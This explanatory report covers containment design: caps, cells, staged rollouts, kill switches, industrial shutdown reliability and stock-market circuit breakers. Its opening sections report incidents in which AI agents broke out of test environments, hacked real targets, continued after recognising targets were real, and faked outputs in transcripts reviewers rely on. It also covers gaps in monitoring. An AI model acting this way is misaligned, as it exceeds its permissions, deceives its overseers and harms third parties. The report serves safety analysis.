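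Persistence also makes layers of protection less effective than the usual calculation implies. Suppose two barriers each fail on one attempt in 1,000. If an agent had to get past both on the same attempt, its chance of success would be one in a million. But an agent that gets past the first barrier and keeps its position can then work on the second, so it needs only about 2,000 attempts on average. OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent controls on the grounds that agents would have to defeat them all simultaneously, but this is true only if someone notices the first breach and closes it. Extra layers still help by giving people time to do that.

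Amazon takes the opposing view, that these were ordinary failures of access control. Anthropic calls its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had been told that everything around them was simulated. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also separates the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which the agent found an unknown flaw. But OpenAI had made basic mistakes too, such as giving many test runs the same credentials for the software server. Its report concludes that limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication remain as important as ever.

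This explains most of the incidents well, since Replit, Amazon, Anthropic and Meta could all have prevented the damage with controls that were already standard. But it does not explain why models given the same opportunity behaved differently. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the oldest model recognised that its target was real and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The newest model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges, but an open connection evidently does not determine how an agent will behave.

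One of the independent investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, considers the OpenAI incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. That can be true even if better access control would have prevented the incident. An operator who blames weak access control should still expect the next agent to test the controls more thoroughly than a careless employee or a faulty program would.

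### What outside reviewers can confirm

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment.

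In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tended to agree that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on confidence in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

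The review was fairly brief, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but removed nothing. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could find gaps in the argument but could not check the evidence behind it. Their criticism is therefore more credible than their agreement.

Limited capability is a sound reason to think a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is a poor basis for long-term plans because it may no longer apply to the next model. Good safeguards might last longer. Companies may also be slow to recognise when their models have become too capable for this reasoning to hold. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much better access to internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible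 that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Reviewers also depend on records that agents may try to alter. In the OpenAI incident, agents deliberately produced false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined. Greenblatt describes these outputs as easily noticed tests, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the original transcripts. The investigation covered only 7–13 July and did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

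According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The true number is probably higher, because the victims in Anthropic's cases had noticed nothing and the company's first search missed a case. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data.

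## How to design damage limits and emergency stops

In several of the failures described so far, people took longer to work out what was wrong than to stop it. Some kinds of containment avoid this delay because they work without a diagnosis. A kill switch, by contrast, works only if someone or something notices the trouble, decides to act and can still reach the system.

### Limits that need no diagnosis

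The simplest limit is a cap on how much a system can do, such as how many orders it can send in a minute or how much money it can spend in a day. Whoever sets the cap does not need to know why the system might exceed it. The cap has to be higher than the busiest legitimate use, or it will interrupt normal work. Something outside the capped system also has to enforce it, and nothing did that for Knight Capital's $2 million account limit. The cap also has to cover all copies of the system together. A company that lets each of 1,000 AI agents spend up to $1,000 a day could lose $1 million a day if they all make the same mistake.

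Narrow permissions limit the kinds of action a system can take instead of the amount. For example, Replit decided to separate live databases from those used in development. Permissions tend to accumulate because people notice at once when one is missing but not when one is no longer needed. Operators therefore have to review them regularly.

Cells limit damage in software as watertight compartments do in a ship. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) describes a design in which an operator runs several complete copies of a service, called cells, and assigns each customer to one of them. The cells share no data. If one of ten equal cells fails, 90% of requests still get through. Cells can limit the damage from a bad update, if the operator updates them one at a time, and from a request that crashes whatever processes it, like the flight plan that stopped the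 British air traffic software. A cell with a fixed maximum size is also small enough to test beyond its breaking point, which would cost too much for a whole large service.

Dividing a service into cells does not necessarily reduce the average loss. If each of ten equal cells fails as often as the undivided service did, there will be ten times as many failures, each a tenth of the size. The operator still gains if small failures are easier to survive. Smaller cells limit the damage more but are harder to run, and AWS (2025) warns that unbalanced cells lose the benefit. If one cell serves half the customers, they all lose service when it fails.

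Cells also need spare capacity, or the failure of one can overload the others. On 20 October 2026, one of the three zones in Google's London cloud region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that work moved automatically to the other two zones, which ran short of capacity, so customers with nothing in the failed zone also had errors and delays. When three equal zones share a load, losing one increases the load on each of the others by half. They can absorb the increase only if they normally use less than two-thirds of their capacity, which means paying for equipment that is idle most of the time.

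### Staged rollout

A staged rollout limits how many machines a bad change can reach before someone notices. Suppose a company sends an update to 10,000 machines, then expands it to a total of 100,000, then 1 million, then 10 million. Suppose also that if the update has a fault, the company has a 90% chance at each stage of detecting it and stopping there.

| Stage reached by the fault | Probability | Machines affected | Contribution to the average |
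|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machines | 90% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 machines | 9% | 100,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 million machines | 0.9% | 1 million | 9,000 |
| All machines | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |

A faulty update released in stages affects about 37,000 machines on average, compared with 10 million if the company releases it to everyone at once. More than a quarter of that average comes from the one faulty update in 1,000 that gets past all three early stages.

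The calculation assumes that a fault missed at one stage is as easy to detect at the next. Some faults can be detected only after the last stage, and staging does not reduce the damage from those. If one faulty update in 20 has such a fault, the average rises from 37,000 machines to about 535,000.

Google had such a fault in June 2025, according to its incident report, which is reproduced on a customer's status page (Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025)). On 29 May, engineers added a feature to the software that checks requests to Google's cloud services. They released it region by region without trouble, because the faulty code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived. One arrived on 12 June with some fields left blank. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region.

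Operators therefore have to release data and settings in stages, as well as code. After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare built a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors the results and automatically reverses a change that causes trouble. The company also runs separate copies of one service for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for non-paying customers first. This protects the customers who depend on the service most, although a fault in a feature that only paying customers use would pass the first stage unnoticed. Gradual releases can still be frequent. Cloudflare started more than 50 for that service in one week.

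The company also has to wait long enough between stages. If a fault takes a day to appear and the stages are an hour apart, the update will reach every machine before anyone sees a problem. But delaying an urgent security fix leaves customers exposed to attack, so the company may reasonably choose shorter stages in that case.

### The parts of a kill switch

A kill switch needs a trigger, someone or something with the authority to use it, and a way to reach the system that does not depend on the system itself. It also needs a safe state to leave the system in, a way to confirm that the system has stopped, and a procedure for restarting it. Any of these can be missing or broken while the others work.

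An emergency trigger should directly measure the condition it guards against. At Google's London site, diesel generators were supposed to start automatically if the mains supply failed, with batteries providing power for about the first five minutes. Staff had opened a circuit breaker on feed B, one of the site's two mains feeds, for repairs. When an underground cable fault cut feed A, the controller should have started the generators. But its sensors were on the far side of the open breaker, where feed B was still live, so the controller registered a healthy supply while no power reached the building. The indicator light for the relief valve at Three Mile Island had a similar defect.

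*Authority* to stop a system depends partly on who is available in the middle of the night, and on what happens if that person is unsure. OpenAI's new rule on severe alerts settles the second question by making a pause the default.

The need for an independent emergency route is easy to overlook because the normal route usually works. The London site had a second controller, but it ran the same logic and used the same sensors. When staff tried to switch the power remotely, the controller blocked them because of the same false reading. They moved the site to a standby supply about an hour after the cable failed. Cloudflare secures its internal systems with its own products, so a large outage can lock out the engineers who have to repair it. Until its recent redesign, only a handful of people had emergency access. It has now built backup access for 18 key services.

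Confirmation that an emergency stop worked has to come from the system being stopped, not from the switch. Norwegian offshore operators test separately whether certain emergency valves close and whether they leak once closed, because a valve can close and still let gas through. The equivalent for software is checking that no copies are still running, which took OpenAI ten days in July 2026.

Restarting can take longer than stopping. In the June 2025 outage, Google disabled the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes, but in one large region so many servers restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Each server should have waited for a random, increasing time between attempts. In London, the data halls had power again at 8:20 a.m., but most services returned only after noon. Engineers held them back while storage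 devices recovered from the sudden power loss, then let traffic in gradually.

A kill switch can also cause an outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers responding to a security flaw on 5 December 2025 used a kill switch for traffic rules to turn off an internal testing tool. They followed the standard procedure, and the switch had worked several times before, but nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but older software then looked for the skipped rule's results and crashed. Customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were affected for 25 minutes. The switch sent its instruction to every server within seconds, which is desirable in an emergency but left no time to notice the mistake.

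### What a delay costs

If a failure does damage at a steady rate, then

loss = rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time).

Separating the three times helps an operator see which one to shorten. In the December outage, Cloudflare's automatic alerts came three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after the alerts, and the reversal took a minute to reach the whole network. A faster switch would have saved at most that last minute. In June 2025, Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code came with a "red button" for disabling it, but the button was not ready until about 25 minutes in, and took roughly another 15 to take effect everywhere. Google could have saved much of that time by preparing and testing the button beforehand.

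Knight Capital lost roughly $10 million a minute. The table applies that rate to three imaginary ways of stopping the trading.

| Method | Detection | Decision | Execution | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff look for the cause first | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 minute | $180 million |
| Staff follow a rule to stop first | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | $40 million |
| Automatic cap | 1 second | none | 1 second | $0.3 million |

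The automatic cap also allows any loss that occurs before the system reaches it, but when damage happens this fast, a human-operated switch would allow far more. The human switch in the second row is still worth having because an automatic trigger responds only to the quantities someone chose to measure, and a person may notice a problem while all of those are within their limits.

The rate of damage often changes during a failure. In a cascade it may grow, and if it doubles every minute, the last minute of delay adds about as much damage as all the earlier ones together. When a bad update reaches every machine at once, most of the damage may happen in the first few minutes, in which case even a quick stop will prevent little of it.

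### Industrial shutdown systems

Oil platforms and chemical plants have long used emergency stops that are separate from the equipment they protect. On a storage tank, for example, a control system regulates filling, and a safety shutdown system with its own level sensor, logic unit and valve stops the flow if the control system fails.

The shutdown system may have nothing to do for years, so a fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it or needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the chance that it fails when needed. Suppose that dangerous hidden faults occur at a constant rate λ and that staff test the system every *T* hours. The chance of a fault between two tests is about λ*T*. On average the fault occurs halfway through the interval, so the system is then out of action for half of it. The chance that the system is out of action at a random moment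 is therefore

*p* ≈ λ*T*/2.

If the system develops one dangerous hidden fault per million hours, *p* is 0.44% when staff test it once a year and 0.04% when they test it monthly.

Engineers can also add a second channel, so that either one can shut down the process. Some faults will disable both channels, however. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives the approximation

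P(both channels fail) ≈ (4/3)*p*² + β*p*,

where β is the share of dangerous hidden faults that have a common cause. The factor of 4/3 is there because faults build up in both channels as the next test approaches, so the channels are more likely to be out of action at the same time than a simple multiplication would suggest. Separately written programs fail together on hard inputs for a mathematically similar reason.

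| Arrangement | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.44% |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.037% |
| Two channels, tested yearly, no shared faults | 0.0026% |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 5% shared | 0.024% |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 12% shared | 0.055% |
| Two channels, tested yearly, 20% shared | 0.090% |

Without shared faults, the second channel would make failure about 170 times less likely. If 5% of faults are shared, it makes failure only 18 times less likely, and the shared faults account for about nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. A third channel subject to the same faults would add little protection.

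The real share of common-cause failures may be higher than 5%. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviews about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It recommends assuming shares of 11–20%, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook had given 5–7%. At the 12% it recommends for shutdown valves, two channels tested once a year are less reliable than a single channel tested every month. The installations differed a great deal, and some had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, so an operator should treat these averages as a starting point. Norwegian rules, quoted in *Annex K* (Hostrup, 2026), require "sufficient independence" between safety barriers, and such data help show whether an operator has achieved it.

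The formula for *p* also assumes that each test finds every hidden fault. *SIL Calculations* (2024), from the 61508 Association, an industry group concerned with a standard for safety systems, works through an example with three pressure sensors and two valves. If yearly tests find every fault, the system fails about once in 717 demands. If the tests find 90% of the hidden faults in the sensors, 98% in the logic unit and 85% in the valves, it fails about once in 295. The valves account for at least three-quarters of the risk in both cases, and the logic unit for well under 1%. A test that only checked whether the logic unit sent the right signal would therefore miss the parts most likely to fail. In a software kill switch, the equivalent of the valve is the mechanism that revokes a password or cuts a connection.

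Repairs can create more risk than hidden faults do. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a two-channel system in which each repair takes a month. Disconnecting both channels during repairs while the plant keeps running adds 0.146% to the chance of failure, 57 times as much as independent hidden faults contribute. Leaving the healthy channel connected reduces the addition to about 0.004%, and stopping the plant during repairs removes it. Similarly, Google's London site was running on one feed during repairs to the other when its cable failed.

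These formulas describe equipment that breaks at random. A software kill switch does not wear out, but it can stop working when someone changes the system around it. Suppose engineers make 20 changes a month and one change in 1,000 disables the switch without anyone noticing. With yearly tests, the switch would be out of action about 11% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure would be about 1%, and an automatic test after every change could bring it close to zero. The chance that a change disables the switch is hard to know in advance, which is another reason to test often.

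### When stopping is not safe

Switching some systems off does not make them safe. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. A power grid can disconnect some customers to keep supplying the rest, but in Spain in 2025 this raised a voltage that was already too high. A trading firm can stop sending orders within a second and still own billions of dollars' worth of shares it never meant to buy, whose price may fall while staff decide what to do. Engineers have to design a reduced mode of operation for such systems in advance. A trading firm might block new orders automatically but let a named person sell the shares it already holds.

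Designers face a similar choice about what software should do when a component it relies on fails. Cloudflare now prefers to *fail stale*, which means continuing with the last configuration that worked. If that is impossible, the software can *fail open*, letting traffic through without the missing check, or *fail closed*, blocking it. Website owners would probably rather have a few unwanted visitors than none, so failing open is sensible for Cloudflare's bot detector, but it would be a bad choice for a check on who may make payments.

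The choice is harder when the check is there for safety. Google's Gemini AI models all share a safety filter. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change interacted badly with certain requests and reduced the filter's capacity. For about two hours, customers in several regions received errors from every Gemini model. If the models had answered without the filter, customers would have had uninterrupted service, but harmful requests might have succeeded. A separate filter for each group of customers would have limited the outage without removing the protection.

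Stopping a service can also harm people who depend on it, even when the decision to stop is right. In June 2026 a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency power shutdown, which cut off some of Google's network equipment. Google rerouted the traffic, but demand at times exceeded capacity on the other routes, and service did not return to normal until 26 June, more than two weeks later. Operators can work out beforehand where the load will go when they shut something down, and whether there is enough capacity for it.

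Automatic stops also cost money when they are false alarms. Suppose a trigger prevents a $100 million loss once every ten years, but also stops the system needlessly once a month, at a cost of $50,000 each time. It saves an average of $10 million a year and costs $600,000, so it is well worth having, even though 120 of every 121 stops are false alarms. But the staff who deal with those false alarms may doubt its value and be tempted to turn it off.

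Industrial systems often reduce false alarms by using three sensors and acting only when at least two agree, so one faulty sensor can neither cause a false stop nor prevent a needed one. With the figures used above and a common-cause share of 5%, this arrangement would fail on 0.03–0.05% of demands, depending on how engineers allow for the additional shared faults, compared with 0.024% for two sensors that could each trigger a stop. The increase is modest because shared faults cause most failures in both arrangements. Three sensors of the same design may still all give the same false alarm.

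### Fallback, drills and deliberate faults

A manual fallback has to handle enough of the work to be useful and start before the reserves run out. In 2023, typing in flight plans by hand was far too slow to keep British flights on time. At Google's London site, the batteries lasted about seven minutes and the manual transfer took an hour. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that staff can restart the generators or switch supplies by hand while the batteries last, and the site's staff practise it twice per shift.

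The best evidence that tests find defects comes from Norway, where Havtil, the offshore safety regulator, collects routine test results from every production operator. In 2025, 73 installations ran an average of 452 fire detector tests each, and 0.2% of the tests failed. Emergency valves on the pipes that carry oil and gas to and from the platforms failed to close in 1.3% of tests, compared with an industry norm of 1% and an average of 2% since 2007. A valve that fails such a test would also have failed in an emergency that day. The chance of failure at a random moment is probably about half the test figure, because each test comes after faults have had a full interval to build up.

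Results varied widely between installations, and some operators had not done all their safety-critical maintenance on schedule. An operator with one emergency stop can learn little about the stop's reliability from its own tests. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a component with two dangerous hidden faults per million hours would pass about 56 yearly tests on average before failing one. Pooling results, as Norway does, shows the failure rate much sooner.

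Routine tests can miss faults that appear only in unusual conditions. Staff had opened the breaker on feed B to repair a problem that a quarterly generator test found six days before the London outage. The test had not revealed the controller fault, which did no harm until that breaker was open. To find the fault in advance, engineers would have had to cut the remaining feed on purpose and see whether the generators started. Deliberately causing a failure to check that the protections work is called *fault injection*. Google ran full tests of this kind after the outage and is checking the controllers at similar sites.

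Fault injection can itself cause an outage, so it is safest to begin with one cell, at a quiet time, with staff ready to reverse it. Drills that leave the system alone are less risky and test the staff. In an April 2026 drill at Cloudflare, more than 200 staff practised using the emergency access they would need if the company's normal tools failed. Cloudflare's account gives no results, so it is weaker evidence than the Norwegian records. Still, an engineer who has never used the emergency access is likely to be slow with it during a real outage.

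Drills should also test a kill switch on different kinds of targets. Cloudflare's had worked well before December 2025, but engineers had used it on only some kinds of rules. An operator can list every kind of thing a switch is supposed to stop and try it on one example of each, starting with the kinds that nobody has ever needed to stop.

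## What trading halts show about emergency stops

American stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts since 1988, so their public record of emergency stops in use is unusually long. It is harder to interpret than the Norwegian valve tests, in which a valve either closed or didn't. A halt is meant to change what traders do next, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

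American share prices had already fallen by over 4% that afternoon amid worries about European government debt. They then dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their report.

The sudden fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge its shares. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This led to a feedback loop:

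1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than a few thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 they had built up.
2. In the same few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The fund's program was tied to volume, so it sold faster.
3. Other buyers became scarce, and the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell by 1.7% in about the same time.

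Standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to about $58 million. At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still submit orders during the pause, according to the futures industry association FIA. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Trading in individual shares continued, and the trouble got worse. Many firms' own systems had paused automatically when prices fell sharply. Each firm had good reason to check its data before resuming, but with so many paused, the only quotes left for some orders were placeholders, which firms post at absurd prices because they must quote at all times. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others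 at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Like the relays at Spanish power plants, the pauses protected the firms that used them but made things worse for everyone else.

### Did the pause end the crash?

The timing suggests that the pause helped, since the price was falling by about 0.1% a second until trading stopped. But one recovery is weak evidence. Automatic pauses start only after large price moves, so they tend to come near the worst moment, when prices would often recover somewhat anyway. Low prices may also have attracted buyers without the pause.

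The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause. It sold the rest by about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the recovery did not depend on the program's selling ending. Buyers must have returned, but this doesn't show whether the pause brought them back. According to FIA, CFTC staff said that the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, but the number of standing orders remained much lower than before. Researchers would need to compare many similar falls, some with a pause and some without, to learn whether pauses bring buyers back.

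The cause of the crash is also disputed. The regulators gave most weight to the large sale. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders often buy or sell the last 100 contracts available at a price just before it moves, which leaves slower traders with a worse price. This does little harm on a calm day but speeds up a fall. Under this account, the market was already fragile because standing ready to buy at all times is expensive, and the firms that do so keep too little capacity for a very large order.

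The size of the sale cannot be the whole explanation. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but that time it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts instead of 20 minutes.

The two accounts are not independent, because the regulators based their description of the trigger partly on an early version of the paper. Outsiders have had difficulty settling the question because the CFTC later cut off academic access to the data. The answer may not matter much for the design of stops, since Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by a coordinated reopening, and the regulators also thought the pause had given traders time to reassess.

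### Market-wide breakers and price bands

The circuit breaker for the whole American stock market did not stop trading that day. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, short of the 10% needed for a halt, and the rules did not allow a 10% fall to stop trading after 2:30 p.m. anyway. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the rules that replaced these in 2012. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

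The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* announced a separate mechanism for single shares, called limit up–limit down. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked at the time. Shares in large companies could not trade more than about 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes. The bands were twice as wide just after the market opened and before it closed. If the best offers stayed at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share paused on every exchange for at least five minutes. A band therefore blocks a brief error without stopping other trades, and trading stops only if the pressure on the price lasts.

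*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) finds in a simulation that price limits and circuit breakers are about equally good at preventing price falls caused by mistaken orders, as long as both allow the same price change over the same period. According to the paper, this result may not hold when prices fall for good reason.

### 24 August 2015

Price bands had their first severe test on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after a sell-off in Asia. They triggered 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's and should be worth about as much as the assets the fund holds. Gerig and Murphy found that trading paused at least once in 302 of 1,569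 ETFs. The quarter of funds that normally followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely.

In the sample Gerig and Murphy studied, 78% of the funds that paused had their first pause in the opening 15 minutes, when the bands were at their widest, so the bands were not too narrow. The trouble came partly from how several safeguards interacted. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens its shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 only 38% of its S&P 500 companies had opened. Traders therefore lacked current NYSE prices for many of the shares the funds held. The late openings can't explain everything, because prices also swung wildly in a fund that follows Nasdaq shares, which open electronically at 9:30.

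ICI, the fund industry's association, points out that some halts came within a minute of a share's opening or reopening. Exchanges also limited how far the price could move in the auction that ends a halt. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that these limits left orders unfilled and slowed the rebound. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* sets out remedies, including wider limits and longer halts when buy and sell orders are out of balance.

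Meanwhile the market-wide breaker did not trip, because the index it relies on was partly out of date. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC's findings, explains that the index used Friday's closing price for every NYSE share that had not yet opened there. The index showed a 5.2% fall, while a large fund that tracks the same companies fell 7.8%. The generator controller at Google's London site had a similar defect. It is less clear that a halt would have helped, because the fund hit its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. A 15-minute halt might have delayed the recovery.

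### The magnet effect and China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% limit, then hit the 7% limit seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both limits again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

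Many observers blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that shows how this can happen even if everyone is calm and well informed. It has two groups of investors, who disagree about how fast dividends will grow. While the market is open, the price lies between the two groups' valuations. Suppose that optimists own 90% of the wealth and value a share at $100, and that pessimists own 10% and value it at $90. The model then gives

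1/price = 0.9/100 + 0.1/90, so the price is about $98.90.

Suppose the market is about to close. Optimists normally borrow to buy extra shares, but they stop because borrowing is too risky if they can't sell when bad news arrives. Pessimists must buy the shares that optimists no longer want, and will pay only $90. The price falls by 9% without any news about dividends. Optimists who expect this sell earlier, which makes prices more volatile and the halt more likely. The price drop is larger when there are few pessimists. If each group owned half the wealth, the price would start at $94.74 and fall less.

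The model leaves out any panic or breakdown that a halt might stop, so it shows the harms of halts and few of their benefits. Its market also stays closed until the end of the period, which is harsher than a 15-minute pause. Even so, a circuit breaker in the model makes very large daily price swings less common, though it makes medium-sized ones more common.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the published version, also tests the predictions. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the market got closer to the trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading became heavier, and sharp falls became more likely relative to rises. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but a market close to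 a 7% fall has usually had very bad news, which can produce it too.

Other studies disagree. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus in earlier work. A study of 439 Taiwanese shares found a magnet effect at both upper and lower price limits, but in a study of US Treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, criticise the data and methods behind much of this research.

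The Chinese evidence is more suggestive. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) finds that, by one measure, the pull of a share's own price limit became six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the trigger for a market-wide halt. This result is based on a small group of shares and on upper limits. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

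### Four halts in March 2020

The American breaker tripped four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The circuit breaker worked mechanically. Trading stopped in all of the more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, made up of exchanges and large trading firms, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm.

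It also found no magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell by 6.1% but did not reach the 7% threshold, and on 16 March it did not reach the 13% threshold. Research by WFE, the exchanges' own industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, including one after just a second, because share prices were catching up with overnight news. Traders had little or no time to rush to sell before these halts, so only the halt on 18 March, which followed two hours of falling prices, is much of a test of the effect.

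The evidence that the halts calmed trading has a similar weakness. The Working Group relies mainly on the fact that prices became steadier after trading resumed, but the first 15 minutes of any day are usually the most volatile, so some improvement was likely anyway on three of the four days. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, comparing changes in the affected trading with changes in a comparison group. It finds that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening, but that people traded more and bought more of the hardest-hit shares. It concludes that the halts helped overall. Hui Chen, a co-author of the magnet model, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts.

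*Stock Market Circuit Breakers Explained*, a broker's guide by Butler, reports that the market-wide breaker had not tripped again by mid-2025. Shorter halts are more common, and some come immediately after economic figures are released. Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied such halts in E-mini futures in *Breaking news* and found that prices systematically departed from the level the news justified, mostly by overshooting it. The Flash Crash pause interrupted a fall that little news could explain, but a halt after real news delays an adjustment that has to happen anyway.

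### Faulty bands in June 2024

On 3 June 2024 the failure was in the safeguard itself, the price bands published by the Consolidated Tape Association, which also combines prices from the American exchanges. Fox Business' *NYSE technical trading glitch hits Berkshire Hathaway, others* (2024) quotes an NYSE statement that a fault in the bands had halted trading in up to 40 securities. The halts began shortly before 9:45 a.m., and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that NYSE resolved the problem not long after 11.

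During the same period, Berkshire Hathaway shares traded at $185, after last closing above $620,000. Pringle (2024) reports in *Traders who scooped up Warren Buffett’s Berkshire Hathaway shares at a massive* that NYSE cancelled every trade at or below $603,718.30. The fault therefore seems to have stopped shares that should have traded and allowed trades that correct bands would have blocked. The association said that new software might have been responsible and went back to the previous version. Using one set of bands keeps the exchanges consistent but exposes them all to the same error.

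### Threshold, length, coordination and reopening

A trading halt triggered by a fixed number of index points becomes more sensitive as the index rises, because the same number of points is a smaller percentage fall. The first American trigger, set in 1988, was a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but this was only 4.5%, and the index had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. When the breaker tripped that month, trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports a view from the time that having two low triggers so close together may have added to the selling. China repeated this mistake in 2016, when it set two triggers only two percentage points apart.

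If a magnet effect exists, a circuit breaker will trip more often than data from before its introduction would suggest, so past data can also mislead whoever sets the threshold. Chen recommends setting the threshold in relation to the market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. In another model, from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a trigger based on volatility instead of price reduces the magnet effect.

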